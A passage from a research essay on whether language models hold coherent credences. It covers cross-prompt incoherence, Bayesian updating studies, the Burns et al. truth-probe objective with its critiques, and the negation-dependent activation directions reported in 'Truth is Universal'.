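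When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly found that judgements from separate conversations were often incoherent, but that access to earlier judgements seemed enough to make the models consistent. The paper suggests that models can apply the rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared across conversations.

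A surviving general factor could be a credence, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is. A language model could have one credence behind all its answers and still distort its answer to each question differently. Answers given separately would then be incoherent, and the model could correct them once it was shown them together. The bifactor approach is useful here because it can estimate how much the answers have in common even when they break the laws of probability.

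### Updating on evidence

Coherence also applies to how credences change. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to incorporate new evidence and measured how far each deviated from Bayes' rule, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian results, while others appeared to follow a learned heuristic, which often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

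Chen and colleagues infer that the language models' probabilistic models of the world are wrong. Suppose a model states a prior of 0.20 for a disease, and says that a symptom appears in 90% of patients with it and 30% of those without. Bayes' rule then gives a patient with the symptom a 0.43 probability of having the disease. If the model's direct answer and the true rate were both 0.60, its probabilities would be incoherent but its direct answer would be correct. Its stated prior and likelihoods would then be poor measures of the information behind that answer. A factor built from them could be stable and still fail to measure that information.

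*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, a 2025 study by Imran and colleagues, tested five families of models trained only to predict text. The larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem. Hofweber and colleagues hold that models trained this way generally have no beliefs and needn't be coherent. So increasing coherence is not a sign that a model aims at truth. Learning to predict text about a coherent world may be enough to produce it.

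A model's direct answer may not be its most coherent one. *From Drift to Coherence* found that models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions drifted at first, then settled into a coherent distribution after enough rounds of resampling. If the settled value differs from the first answer, researchers have to decide which one the general factor should represent.

### Truth and negation in a model's activations

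Researchers have also looked for beliefs in models' activations, and have had to separate content from format there too. Burns and colleagues proposed a probe in 2022 that needs no answer key. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, give its training objective. The probe assigns a number q₁ to a statement and q₂ to its negation, and training minimises

(q₁ + q₂ − 1)² + min(q₁, q₂)²

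The first term is zero when the numbers add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But a probe that gives 1 to every "yes" version and 0 to every "no" version has a loss of zero, even though its output doesn't depend on which answer is true.

Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average activation of the "yes" versions from each "yes" activation, and did the same for the "no" versions. Like an intercept, this removes only the average difference between "yes" and "no", so any difference that varies between propositions remains.

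Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that many features besides truth can satisfy the objective. For example, if the prompt mentions a character's opinion, negating a statement flips whether it matches that opinion, just as it flips whether the statement is true. Hess and Levine suggest training the probe on several related events, so that its outputs must also obey rules such as P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). This would exclude many accidental features, but not the opinions of a coherent character or a coherent prediction of what raters believe, so coherence can't show that a belief is the model's own.

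Bürger and colleagues found a closer parallel to method factors. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), they report that including negated statements reveals two directions in the activations that separate true from false. One works for all statements, and the other reverses when the statement contains a negation. In simplified form:

| Statement | True? | General direction | Negation-dependent direction |
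|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | +1 | −1 |

The two directions are indistinguishable in affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those might learn the sum of the two directions, which is +2 for "Paris is in France" and −2 for "Paris is in Spain", but zero for both negated statements. Using templates 1 to 4 without the reversed statements causes the same problem. Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in several families of models and in German, though all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

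If a language model's answers depended on the negation-dependent direction, it would tend to agree with both statements about France and disagree with both about Spain. A bifactor model would represent this tendency as an agreement factor. The tendency would depend on where Paris is, so it would not be a general habit of saying "yes". The separation in activations could therefore help explain an agreement factor in the answers, but nobody appears to have tested whether the two are related.

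The two 2026 probe studies described earlier give little reason to trust a probe over the model's answers. To show that a model uses a direction as a credence, researchers would have to change its activations along that direction. The model's numerical reports, ratings and bets about a proposition should then all move together, and its agreement with the proposition's negation should move the other way.
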